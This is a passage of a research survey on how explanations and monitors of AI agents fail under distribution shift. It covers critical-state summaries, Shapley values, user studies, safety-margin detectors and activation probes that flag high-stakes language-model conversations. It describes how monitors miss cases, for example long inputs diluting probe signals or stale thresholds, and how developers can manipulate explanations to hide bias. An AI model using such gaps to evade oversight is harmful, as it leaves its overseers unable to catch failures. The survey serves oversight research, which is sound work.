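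An engineer can find out how a policy would act in a state by giving it that state as input, without knowing what would happen next. States from earlier, less skilled versions of the agent or from simulation can therefore fill part of the gap in the data. Estimating or explaining the agent's return from old data is harder, because that also requires knowing how the environment would respond.

### Simplified models of transformers

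Friedman and colleagues tested whether faithfulness falls outside the reference distribution. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. It appeared to calculate the nesting depth in its first layer, then use that depth in its second layer to find the matching open bracket through attention, which determines how much each earlier symbol influences the current prediction.

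The researchers simplified this attention in three ways. Two used the network's internal values on 1,000 training sequences. One of these kept only the few directions in which the values varied most, and the other grouped the values into clusters and replaced each value with the centre of its cluster. The third used no data and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring symbol.

On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network with only four directions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often gave different answers. On sequences nested more deeply than in training, a version with eight directions did poorly in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well. Someone studying the simplified networks would have underestimated how well the original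 handled unfamiliar sequences. The researchers' analysis suggests that the simplification kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, which was enough for easy sequences but not for harder ones.

The method that used no data erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it did slightly better than the original's roughly 75% accuracy. An overseer who relied on it would have been a little too confident in the original.

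Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks on Java functions to predict the next character of code, then simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java, possibly because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

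These results support the premise that faithfulness can fall when the data change, though it did not fall in every test. The networks were small, and the researchers did not measure whether the errors occurred in high-stakes situations. They suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of data might reduce the drop in faithfulness. But the simplification may still discard a feature that varies little in the network's internal values, even if the network depends on that feature in new situations.

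### Explanations of the mechanism

One objection is that some explanations describe how an agent calculates its choice, and such a description may hold wherever the agent does the same calculation. For example, "find the most recent open bracket" makes sense at any depth. The simplification that used no data partly supports this objection because it remained faithful on new patterns. It failed on deeper nesting, but that failure may also have a mechanical explanation. The researchers found that the original network often gave the most attention to the right bracket at those depths but also gave too much to others, so a more detailed description of the attention might have predicted these errors.

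A mechanism can stay hidden, however, if nothing in the reference data activates it. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Early studies of the retina used simple bars and grids, but some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with those patterns could not have revealed the cells' function. Similarly, a part of the robot's network that reacts only to open dock gates would look inactive in a study of training images with the gates closed.

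### Impossible inputs

An engineer can also ignore the data distribution when calculating Shapley values, by replacing the unknown features with values drawn independently of the known ones. In the road-sign example, the direction then receives all the credit, because changing the distance never changes the car's turn. More generally, a feature that the policy does not use always receives zero credit.

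However, the combined values may describe a state that cannot exist, such as a robot that is both on the ground floor and in a lift between two upper floors. The policy never trained on such states, so its choices there may mean nothing. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels as a dog. If a method explains a picture of a dog by blacking out parts of it, this tendency may strongly affect the explanation.

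Developers could also exploit this problem. Yeh and colleagues describe earlier work in which Slack and others changed a model only on unnatural inputs. The explanations could then make the model look unbiased while it remained biased on real data. According to Yeh and colleagues, developers can also manipulate methods that respect the data distribution, by using rare inputs. They propose a kind of Shapley value robust to changes in the model's behaviour on such inputs.

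This robustness to rare inputs is a drawback for an overseer. If an agent behaves differently only at the dock edge, which is very rare in the reference data, the explanation will hardly show the difference.

Whether an input is impossible also depends on the environment. A sign reading "left, 10 miles" never appears on the car's usual route but would be ordinary elsewhere. An engineer would discover that the car uses only the direction by testing it on that sign. The engineer therefore needs to distinguish combinations that could occur in deployment from those that could not occur anywhere, which takes knowledge of the world as well as of the training data.

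### Unfaithful explanations and the wrong states

An explanation can mislead because it does not match the agent, or because it accurately describes the agent in unimportant states. The simplified bracket networks were unfaithful on new patterns, where their predictions differed from the original network's. A video of 50 training rounds without the dock may be completely faithful, since the robot did everything it shows.

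| | Unfaithful explanation | Faithful explanation of the wrong states |
|---|---|---|
| How to find the problem | Compare its predictions with the agent's actions in states expected in deployment | Compare the states it covers with those expected in deployment |
| What to change | The explanation, for example by fitting it to more varied states or keeping more detail | The selection of states |

The usual test of faithfulness on training data may miss both problems. The video would get a perfect score, and greater accuracy would not add the missing scene. The mismatch is harder to see with Shapley values because the state being explained may be the right one while the comparison states are not. Even if an engineer calculated the robot's Shapley values at the dock edge correctly, the values would describe how its behaviour there differs from its average behaviour in training. To compare it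 with the robot's behaviour in deployment, the engineer would have to replace the reference distribution and recalculate the values.

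## Whether such explanations mislead overseers

Whether an explanation misleads depends on what people conclude from it. A video that leaves out the loading dock does no harm to an overseer who knows the dock is missing. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on people. An explanation is misleading if people make worse predictions or decisions with it than they would without it or by guessing, and merely uninformative if it makes no difference.

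Comparing people's predictions with chance can give a different result from comparing them with the predictions of people who saw no explanation. Suppose the delivery robot could do any of three things at the dock edge, so a random guess is right one time in three. Most people may assume that robots are competent, and only one in ten may predict that this one drives off. If one in ten still predict it after watching a video, the video hasn't changed how well people predict, even though they do much worse than chance. A score below chance shows that people share a false belief, but researchers need a group that saw no explanation to find out whether the explanation caused it.

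### Critical states in a familiar setting

The main evidence in favour of showing people critical states comes from two user studies by Huang and colleagues. In one, 72 people judged a program that plays Pong. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand. One set was correct, and each of the others left out one critical state, included one harmless state, or showed the program making one wrong move. A comparison group learned only that the program won 95% of its games. Participants rated their trust in the program and said in which of six situations they would take control.

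People who saw the wrong move gave significantly lower ratings on all three trust questions than people who saw the correct set. Leaving out a critical state or adding a harmless one had no significant effect on the ratings. People who saw these errors tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Almost half of those who had watched the program handle similar situations correctly would still have taken over.

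The groups had only about 12 people each, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Still, it suggests that people react much more strongly to a mistake they can see than to an absent situation, though the absent situation may be the important one after a shift.

The other study, with 60 people, used two policies for driving on a simulated motorway. Policy A, which had trained for longer, crashed once in 700 steps, and Policy B once in 640. Their average results were similar, but B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A could handle. Participants saw either ten critical states for each policy, a one-minute recording of each policy, or each policy's behaviour in randomly chosen states. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations, seven of them critical.

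People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A. The other groups showed no such difference. Those who had seen the critical states also gave A higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

Policy B treated some harmless situations as critical. It also failed in simple traffic, which fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that a policy with the wrong critical states has not understood its task. However, one pair of policies is too little evidence to settle the question.

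In the seven critical situations, however, people who had seen critical states were less inclined to take control from either policy than people in the other groups. This may be appropriate for A, but B fails in at least two of the test situations. Seeing critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but it may also have made them too willing to leave the worse one in control. All the test situations came from the kind of traffic in which the policies had trained, so the study did not test what happens after a shift.

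### An agent that starts in another room

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested a shift in starting states. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a small grid of four connected rooms, and it always started in the same room. In the test it started in a different room and usually failed.

Participants watched ten videos from the training environment. One group saw randomly chosen runs, and another saw runs containing the agent's most critical states. A third group saw runs in which a separate program interrupted the agent, steered it to a place picked uniformly at random from everywhere it could reach, and then let it continue on its own. Each participant then answered ten questions. In each, they saw the beginning of a test run and chose which of three continuations showed the agent they had been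 watching.

| Videos | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 10 | 4% |
| Runs with critical states | 10 | 15% |
| Runs from varied states | 10 | 36% |
| Guessing | – | 33% |

In the first two groups, no video showed the agent in the room where the test began. The videos were faithful, since the agent did succeed from its usual room. But one wrong continuation came from a policy that always succeeded, and people probably chose it because it matched what they had seen. The other showed a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

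Each group had only ten people, and all ten questions concerned the same agent, so one false belief could produce ten wrong answers. If each person had picked a single belief at random and stuck to it, the probability that all ten would pick a wrong one would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 4%. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the 15%, because the probability that at most one of the ten would pick the right belief is about 10%, and the probability that at most two would is about 30%.

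Frost and colleagues concluded that the random and critical-state videos actively misled people. If that means people did worse than they would have by guessing, it is true of the random videos and probably true of the critical-state videos. We don't know whether people did worse than they would have without videos, because every participant watched videos before answering. The researchers noticed that many participants already held assumptions, such as that an agent which does well in one situation does well everywhere. The videos may have strengthened that assumption or only failed to correct it.

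People did somewhat better with critical states than with ordinary recordings. Frost and colleagues picked the critical states by entropy, which Huang and colleagues had found less reliable than action values. A better measure would not have helped here, because the states would still have come from runs that never entered the other room.

In a second task, people predicted whether an agent would succeed. One agent succeeded only from the top-left room and another only from the bottom-right room, and the questions covered all four rooms. Accuracy was 63% among people who saw random videos, 64% among those who saw critical states and 69% among those who saw varied states. Each group had 17 to 21 people, and the differences were not significant. If the four rooms were equally common in the questions, someone who always predicted failure would have scored 75%.

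The experiment used one simple environment, and the researchers chose a starting room where they knew the agent failed. The experiment shows that accurate recordings from training can leave people confidently wrong about deployment, but not how often this happens.

### Familiar scenes and harmful updates

A larger study found a similar weakness in explanations drawn from a familiar setting. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava. After each round of corrections, the software proposed replacing the agent's policy with the one from a small set of trained policies that best matched the corrections. The researchers told participants that the replacement could be better or worse than the old policy.

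Some participants saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given their corrections. Others saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. Participants then chose which policy to keep, and the researchers checked each choice against the policies' average scores on 18 boards.

When the new policy was worse on average, people chose correctly 42.0% of the time after demonstrations on the familiar board and 72.7% of the time after demonstrations on the contrasting one. But when an update had helped, people who saw the familiar board were better at judging its effect on that board. They were correct 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the contrasting board. The demonstrations were therefore informative about the states they showed but a poor guide to other states.

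Guessing would give 50%, so the 42% is better evidence that the familiar board was uninformative about other boards than that it misled people. Participants could not tell that anything was missing. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, and those who saw the familiar board rated it higher on how well it showed the effect of their corrections.

### Comparing the world with what the agent expected

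Training data can also make an explanation more useful after a shift, if the explanation shows how the new situation differs from the old one. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simple video game with a fixed layout. When they then removed, moved or blocked an object, the agents failed or wasted time.

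Each agent had learned a policy and a model that predicts the next scene from the current one. The researchers added a model that works backwards, and used it to draw the scene in which the agent would have taken the right action. All 70 participants watched the failed runs and saw four snapshots from each. About half also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the agent had expected. All participants had to pick from 16 combinations of which object had caused the failure and what had happened to it.

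| Change to the environment | Correct without the pictures | Correct with the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 3% | 27% |
| Essential object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Essential object blocked | 27% | 62% |
| Essential object removed | 42% | 84% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

These are large gains, but participants were diagnosing a failure that had already happened. They knew that someone had tampered with the environment, and the snapshots included the moment when the agent went wrong. An overseer deciding whether to deploy an agent has neither advantage. Singh and colleagues also point out that the backward model learned from the same data as the agent, so it may produce poor pictures when the right scene would be very different from anything in training.

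People who saw the pictures also reported significantly more trust in the system, even though the agent performed badly in every scenario they watched. Understanding why an agent fails does not necessarily justify trusting it, though it does give people reason to trust their own diagnosis.

### Reliance on predictions after a shift

An overseer who becomes more sceptical in unfamiliar situations would be partly protected against a misleading explanation. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured this scepticism for single predictions. People predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in another, and a person's profession from a short biography in a third. Each task had 1,296 participants.

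The software that assisted participants was trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 and on longer biographies. Half of the test cases were younger defendants or shorter biographies, and on these the software was less accurate, by about 10 percentage points for defendants and 7 for biographies. Some participants saw its predictions with the most important details highlighted in colour. In an interactive version, they could also change the details and see how the prediction changed.

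For defendants, people agreed with the software less often on the unfamiliar cases, including those where it was wrong. In the pretrial task, the same drop appeared among participants who never saw the software's predictions, so scepticism about the software cannot explain all of it. At least part must come from people's own judgments of young defendants, which happened to differ more from the software's. For biographies, people who saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

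In the pretrial task, people who saw predictions and highlights for young defendants agreed with wrong predictions more often than people who had no help. Their overall accuracy was not significantly different, so the help did not mislead them on balance. Every group that saw predictions also saw explanations, so their effects cannot be separated. The interactive version did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions, although participants in both defendant tasks were more likely to call it useful.

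By contrast, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied on a model more in unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. One possible reason is that people had too little information to judge those cases themselves, which Liu and colleagues think may be why people turned to the software on short biographies. If a shift makes a case harder for both the person and the machine, the person may rely on the machine more when it is less reliable.

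Results from one task may therefore be weak evidence about another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested combinations of human and AI predictions on new topics, and also found that the relation between the two can change with the topic in ways that are hard to anticipate.

### Cues that nobody thought to look for

An overseer may overlook a problem because of gaps in the data, or because the model depends on a cue that is present in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Such a model fails when the cue disappears or appears in the wrong place. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on such cues and asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use.

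Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important pixels, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. In half of the conditions, the researchers warned participants about possible irrelevant cues. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

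| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, so none misled people about it. But 3 is the undecided middle of the scale, so no unwarned group clearly rejected the model. Showing people influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model, and concept scores require someone to name the suspicious concept in advance.

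Heat maps can also raise false alarms. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for the dog-breed task with an ideal one that marked only the irrelevant tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. An overseer who saw the tag highlighted could have rejected a sound model.

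*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal unknown cues, and argues that some kinds may be effective. But a measurable difference between explanations helps overseers only if they notice it and know what it means.

### Showing more varied states

The varied videos in Frost and colleagues' study are the most direct remedy for a summary that omits important states. They raised people's accuracy from 4% or 15% to 36%, a statistically significant gain. But guessing would also give about 36%, so the videos removed a false belief without giving people an accurate one.

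Steering the agent through the environment, instead of placing it at random, ensures that every scene can really occur, but it also limits the method to places the agent can reach in the training environment. Frost and colleagues do not expect the method to help if deployment opens a room that was closed in training or changes how every movement works. The method can help when a local change only pushes the agent into an unfamiliar place, because the agent will usually behave there as it did in the video.

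Their environment was also small enough for them to write a perfect steering program by hand. In a large building, ten evenly spread starting points would probably still miss the dock edge. The researchers suggest combining the approach with critical states. A program would first collect varied runs, then pick the ones where the choice of action matters most.

Solomon and colleagues' contrasting boards are another way to choose. To find them, a developer must run both policies on every candidate board and know the correct score. This is possible in a simulator, but not for a dock that the simulator lacks. The board with the largest difference may also be unrepresentative, for example if a new policy is slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one.

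### Stating what an explanation covers

An easier remedy is to say which states an explanation is based on. For the delivery robot, a summary could list how often the robot passed the junction, the ramp and the dock edge in training. An overseer who knows that the new delivery schedule includes the dock would then see that the summary's information about the dock is based on a single visit.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) studied how people respond when told whether a health model's input differs from its training data. Participants trusted predictions with a low confidence score less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. The score can improve their decisions only if it is low in the right cases, and automatic detectors of unfamiliar situations make mistakes.

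A general warning is probably not enough. Solomon and colleagues told everyone that updates could make the agent worse, yet people who had seen only the familiar board still made mostly wrong choices after a harmful update. A statement of coverage is more specific because it names the missing states. Adding one to the videos in Frost and colleagues' experiment, such as "the agent always started in the top-left room," would be a simple test of whether it corrects the false belief.

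### Showing experts the records behind an estimate

Overseers also receive estimates of how well a new policy would perform, calculated from old data. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a method that finds the records on which such an estimate depends most, so that an expert can check them. If V̂ is the estimate from all the data and V̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without record j, the influence of that record is

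|V̂₋ⱼ − V̂| / |V̂|

In their experiments, the researchers flagged every record with an influence above 5%. A record is one step (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) for fitted Q evaluation, and a whole trajectory for importance sampling. Recalculating the estimate from scratch for every record would take too long, so they derived formulas that give the exact influence.

If an expert considers the flagged records typical, the estimate becomes somewhat more credible. If a record looks like an error, the engineers can correct or remove it and recalculate, or reject the estimate. Sometimes an influential record leads to a state where the new policy would take an action unlike any recorded there, and the engineers can then conclude without an expert that the data are insufficient.

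Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on a simulator of tumour growth, where they knew the true value of a chemotherapy plan. With enough data, the estimate was within 1% of the true value and the method flagged nothing. With too little data, the estimate was off by 38%, and the method flagged a sequence that ended in a dead end. In another case, a few extreme patients caused an error of 23%, and the method flagged only records from those patients.

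The researchers also applied the method to real records of intensive-care patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The evaluation data contained 6,863 steps from 346 patients, and six steps exceeded the influence threshold. One had an influence of 29%. It showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise stable and alert. An intensive-care doctor judged this to be either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another flagged step, treatment seemed to come too late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected these records, neither step was influential any more.

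This convincingly shows that experts can find errors that statistics alone would miss. However, it does not show that the corrected estimate was closer to the truth, because it is not a controlled study and nobody knows the policy's true value for real patients.

The method can also give false reassurance about rare states. In the earlier example of 1,000 reweighted training rounds, suppose only one round includes the dock edge. If the robot drove off the edge in that round, the round accounts for about 97% of the estimated loss, and the method will flag it. If the robot made no mistakes in that round, removing it changes the estimate by only about 0.1%. The method then flags nothing at the dock, although the estimate leaves out the robot's largest source of loss. An expert would therefore examine the round if it made the estimated loss too high, but not if it made the estimate too low.

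If no recorded round includes the dock, there is no record of it to flag. Gottesman and colleagues caution that an estimate without influential records may still be wrong for other reasons. An expert who knows the building could notice that the dock is missing, but only by comparing the records with the planned deployment, and a list of influential records does not prompt that comparison.

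## Automatic detection of high-stakes moments in use

Overseers can also step in after deployment, when an agent reaches a high-stakes state. But one person may be responsible for dozens of robots or thousands of conversations and cannot watch them all. A detector that flags high-stakes states as they occur would show that person where to look. Developers have to tune the detector before deployment, so a shift can affect it as well as the agent.

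### Criticality measured by random actions

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, began by defining what such a detector should predict. The true criticality of a moment is the return an agent would lose, on average, by taking n random actions in a row and then going back to its policy π:

c(n) = E[return under π] − E[return after n random actions, then π]

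With n = 1, this resembles the best-minus-average measure based on Q-values. The result is in units of reward, so an operator can read it as points or parcels lost.

To measure how high-stakes a state was, the researchers saved the game at that state, replayed it from there many times with different random actions, and averaged the loss. This is too slow for live use, so a deployed system needs a proxy it can compute immediately from the agent's network. The researchers used the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values or, for an agent without Q-values, between the highest and lowest log-probabilities of its actions.

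To link the proxy to true criticality, Grushin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes and picked one moment from each, half at random and half to cover the full range of proxy values. At each moment they measured the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They then estimated the 95th percentile of true criticality for each proxy value and each n. The safety margin is the largest n for which this percentile, and the percentile for every smaller n, is within the loss the operator will tolerate. The margins go into a lookup table, which takes almost no time to consult. On episodes held back from the calibration, true criticality stayed below the estimated 95th percentile in 93% to 100% of cases.

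They also tested whether low safety margins precede failures in Beamrider, an Atari game in which the player's ship can be destroyed. The lowest 5% of margins contained 47% of the losses for an agent trained with the A3C algorithm and 22% for one trained with another algorithm, APE-X. Flagging 5% of moments at random would catch about 5% of losses, so the method did much better than chance for both agents.

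However, these are the shares of losses that were flagged, not prevented. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), an earlier summary of the work, explains that a loss was counted if the proxy was in its top 5% just before the ship was destroyed. That may be too late for a person to act, and the experiment involved no people.

The definition also misses high-stakes states where the agent always fails. If the delivery robot always drives off the dock, random actions there can only help, so the true criticality is zero or negative. Even so, the proxy was often high before a loss in Beamrider. Grushin and colleagues attribute this to similar situations where the agent had learned that its choice mattered. After a shift, the agent may have no similar situations to learn from.

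### The calibration step that a shift breaks

The definition of true criticality applies in any environment, and the network produces a proxy value for any state. But the table that links proxy values to true criticality may be unreliable after a shift, because its 95% levels describe only the moments in the recorded runs.

Suppose the delivery robot has the same proxy value in 100 recorded moments. In 97 of them it is on the ramp, where four random actions lose 1 point on average, and in three it is at the dock edge, where they lose 75. The 95% level is 1 point, so an operator who tolerates a loss of 1 point gets a margin of at least four actions, assuming that fewer actions don't lose more. In deployment, the robot is at the dock edge in 30 of every 100 moments with this proxy value. The table still gives the same margin, but the expected loss now exceeds the tolerance 30% of the time instead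 of 3%.

Ice on the ramp would do more damage. It could make the loss there ten times as large, but the proxy would stay the same if the network could not see the ice or had never learned its effects. The expected loss would then exceed the tolerance at each of these moments.

A shift that only makes some proxy values more common leaves the table correct, but it can produce more flags than the overseer can review. A threshold that flagged 5% of moments in the recorded runs might flag 20% in deployment. Grushin and colleagues dropped the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values from the calibration because they had too little data on such values, and a shift may make them common.

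Recalibrating the table means measuring true criticality again in the new environment. This is feasible in a simulator that includes the change, but with a real robot at a real dock, the random actions would cause the accidents the detector is meant to prevent. Grushin and colleagues leave the transfer from simulator to reality for future research.

### Probes for language models

Random actions are a poor test of a language model, because random tokens would only produce gibberish. Developers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) as input. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

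McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which the text indicates that the interaction might lead to significant harm. Their preferred design, the attention probe, learns two vectors, q and v. If a_t is the activation at token t, the score is

Σ w_t (v · a_t), where w_t = exp(q · a_t) / Σ exp(q · a_j).

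The vector v measures how high-stakes each token looks, and q determines how much the token counts.

The training data were about 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote based on pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations. The researchers then tested the probe on six other data sets, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Five came from natural sources, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts, and the sixth contained synthetic examples of tool use. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, which makes the test easier than real use.

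The performance measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random high-stakes example a higher score than a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5. The attention probe averaged about 0.92 on the six sets, compared with over 0.99 on synthetic test data. Language-model monitors that performed about as well needed roughly a million times as much computation.

A classifier with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms have to be rare. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes examples, the probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model detected 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using the probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a language model. If the probe confidently misclassifies a case, the language model never receives it and cannot correct the mistake.

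### Why another study found a large drop

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bajwa and Poesio trained five kinds of high-stakes probe on part of the synthetic data that McKenzie and colleagues had used. They tested the probes on the same 2,984 chatbot conversations as the earlier study. Every probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower on these conversations than on synthetic test data. The table compares the attention probes in the two studies.

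| | McKenzie and colleagues | Bajwa and Poesio |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the language model | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training examples | About 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Layer that the probe reads | 31 of 80 | 20 of 32 |
| AUROC on synthetic test data | Over 0.99 | 0.996 |
| AUROC on chatbot conversations | 0.95 | 0.755 |

Both probes were almost perfect on synthetic data, so a developer who had only those results could not have told which one would fail.

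Bajwa and Poesio think the size of the language model is the most plausible reason for the gap in the table. McKenzie and colleagues had tested the effect of size with their own method. Their average AUROC over the six sets was 0.887 with an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.913 with 27 billion and 0.916 with 70 billion. The largest and smallest models differ by only 0.03, but the gap in the table is almost 0.2. Size could explain most of that gap only if nearly all of the 0.03 difference came from the chatbot conversations.

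The amount of training data is an unlikely reason. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained high-stakes probes on a model with 27 billion parameters and found little improvement beyond 110 to 170 synthetic examples. Probes trained on 590 examples averaged 0.97 on the chatbot conversations. Probes on three smaller models scored lower overall, which fits the explanation based on model size.

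The two studies also differ in method. Bajwa and Poesio left out the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns, which made up 53% of the training tokens, and used a simpler probe to choose the layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared probe designs on separate examples from four of the six test sources, including the chatbot conversations, so their probe was better matched to that test. Neither study varied these choices one at a time. Running Bajwa and Poesio's procedure on a 70-billion-parameter model, as they suggest, would test the effect of model size directly.

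Probes trained on short inputs can also fail on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report this failure in probes for cyberattack requests. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text, and attention probes raised too many false alarms. Probes that use only the highest-scoring tokens handled long inputs better, but good performance across other shifts also required more varied training data. These findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

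Developers can adapt a probe if they know something about how it will be used. When Checkervarty described the expected kinds of conversation to the models that wrote the training data, average AUROC rose from 0.84–0.90 to 0.93–0.95. McKenzie and colleagues clearly improved performance with just 32 labelled examples from the test sources.

### Alarming text and decisive actions

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not find critical states as defined for an agent, because its labels describe the situation in the text rather than the effect of the model's next action. The table gives invented examples of how the stakes of the situation can differ from the effect of the next action.

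| | The model's action is decisive | The model's action hardly matters |
|---|---|---|
| The text sounds high-stakes | A user describes an overdose and asks whether to wait until morning | A user wants the commas corrected in an article about a dam failure |
| The text sounds routine | An agent is about to clear a folder that holds the only copy of a database | A user asks for a dinner recipe |

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe produced both false positives and false negatives. It flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It also missed cases in the tool-use data where the stakes depended on the setting. For example, looking up a share price is routine in most conversations but can be high-stakes when the agent supplies a trading company with live data.

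Tool use, where the model acts in the world instead of only talking, was also the hardest category for Checkervarty's probes. Their average AUROC was 0.82 on tool use, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 on the other three test sets. Wrong labels may explain some of the difference, since a language model that checked the disputed tool-use examples rejected about a fifth of the labels.

Researchers could measure how decisive a reply is by sampling several alternatives and comparing what follows each one, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues did for agents that use tools. Neither McKenzie and colleagues nor Bajwa and Poesio compared their probes' scores with such measurements, so it is unknown how well those scores identify decisive actions.

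An alarm also has to come before the action. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) evaluated alarms that monitor a language model's reply token by token. A rule based on the maximum reply length separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.999, but it never gave an early warning. Among probes with an AUROC above 0.99, one warned early in 80% of failures and another in 38%.

### What a fixed review budget catches

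Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, its staff can review 500 of those, and 1% of the total are high-stakes. The detector flags 1% of the 99,000 ordinary conversations, or 990 false alarms, and the staff pick at random from everything flagged. The table uses the detection rates from the two studies.

| Detection rate | High-stakes conversations flagged | All conversations flagged | High-stakes conversations found in 500 reviews |
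|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (Bajwa and Poesio, synthetic data) | 944 | 1,934 | 244 |
| 43% (McKenzie and colleagues, six test sets) | 430 | 1,420 | 151 |
| 7% (Bajwa and Poesio, chatbot conversations) | 73 | 1,063 | 34 |
| No detector | – | – | 5 |

The weakest detector is still about seven times as good as choosing conversations at random, but because of the shift, the staff miss 210 of the 244 cases they expected to find. Hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because even if they read every flagged conversation, they would find 73 high-stakes ones and miss the other 927.

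The example also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Bajwa and Poesio could choose a threshold with that rate because they had labels for the new conversations. A developer who keeps the old threshold after a shift does not know the new rate. If it rose to 10%, there would be 9,900 false alarms a day.

Staff can check for such a decline by using 100 of the 500 daily reviews for conversations chosen at random from the whole service. With the best detector, this would reduce the number of high-stakes conversations found each day from 244 to about 196. In a month, staff would find about 30 high-stakes conversations in the random sample. The detector should have flagged about 28 of them if it still worked as well as it did on synthetic data, but only about two if its detection rate had fallen to 7%. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, finding 30 this way would take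 ten months.
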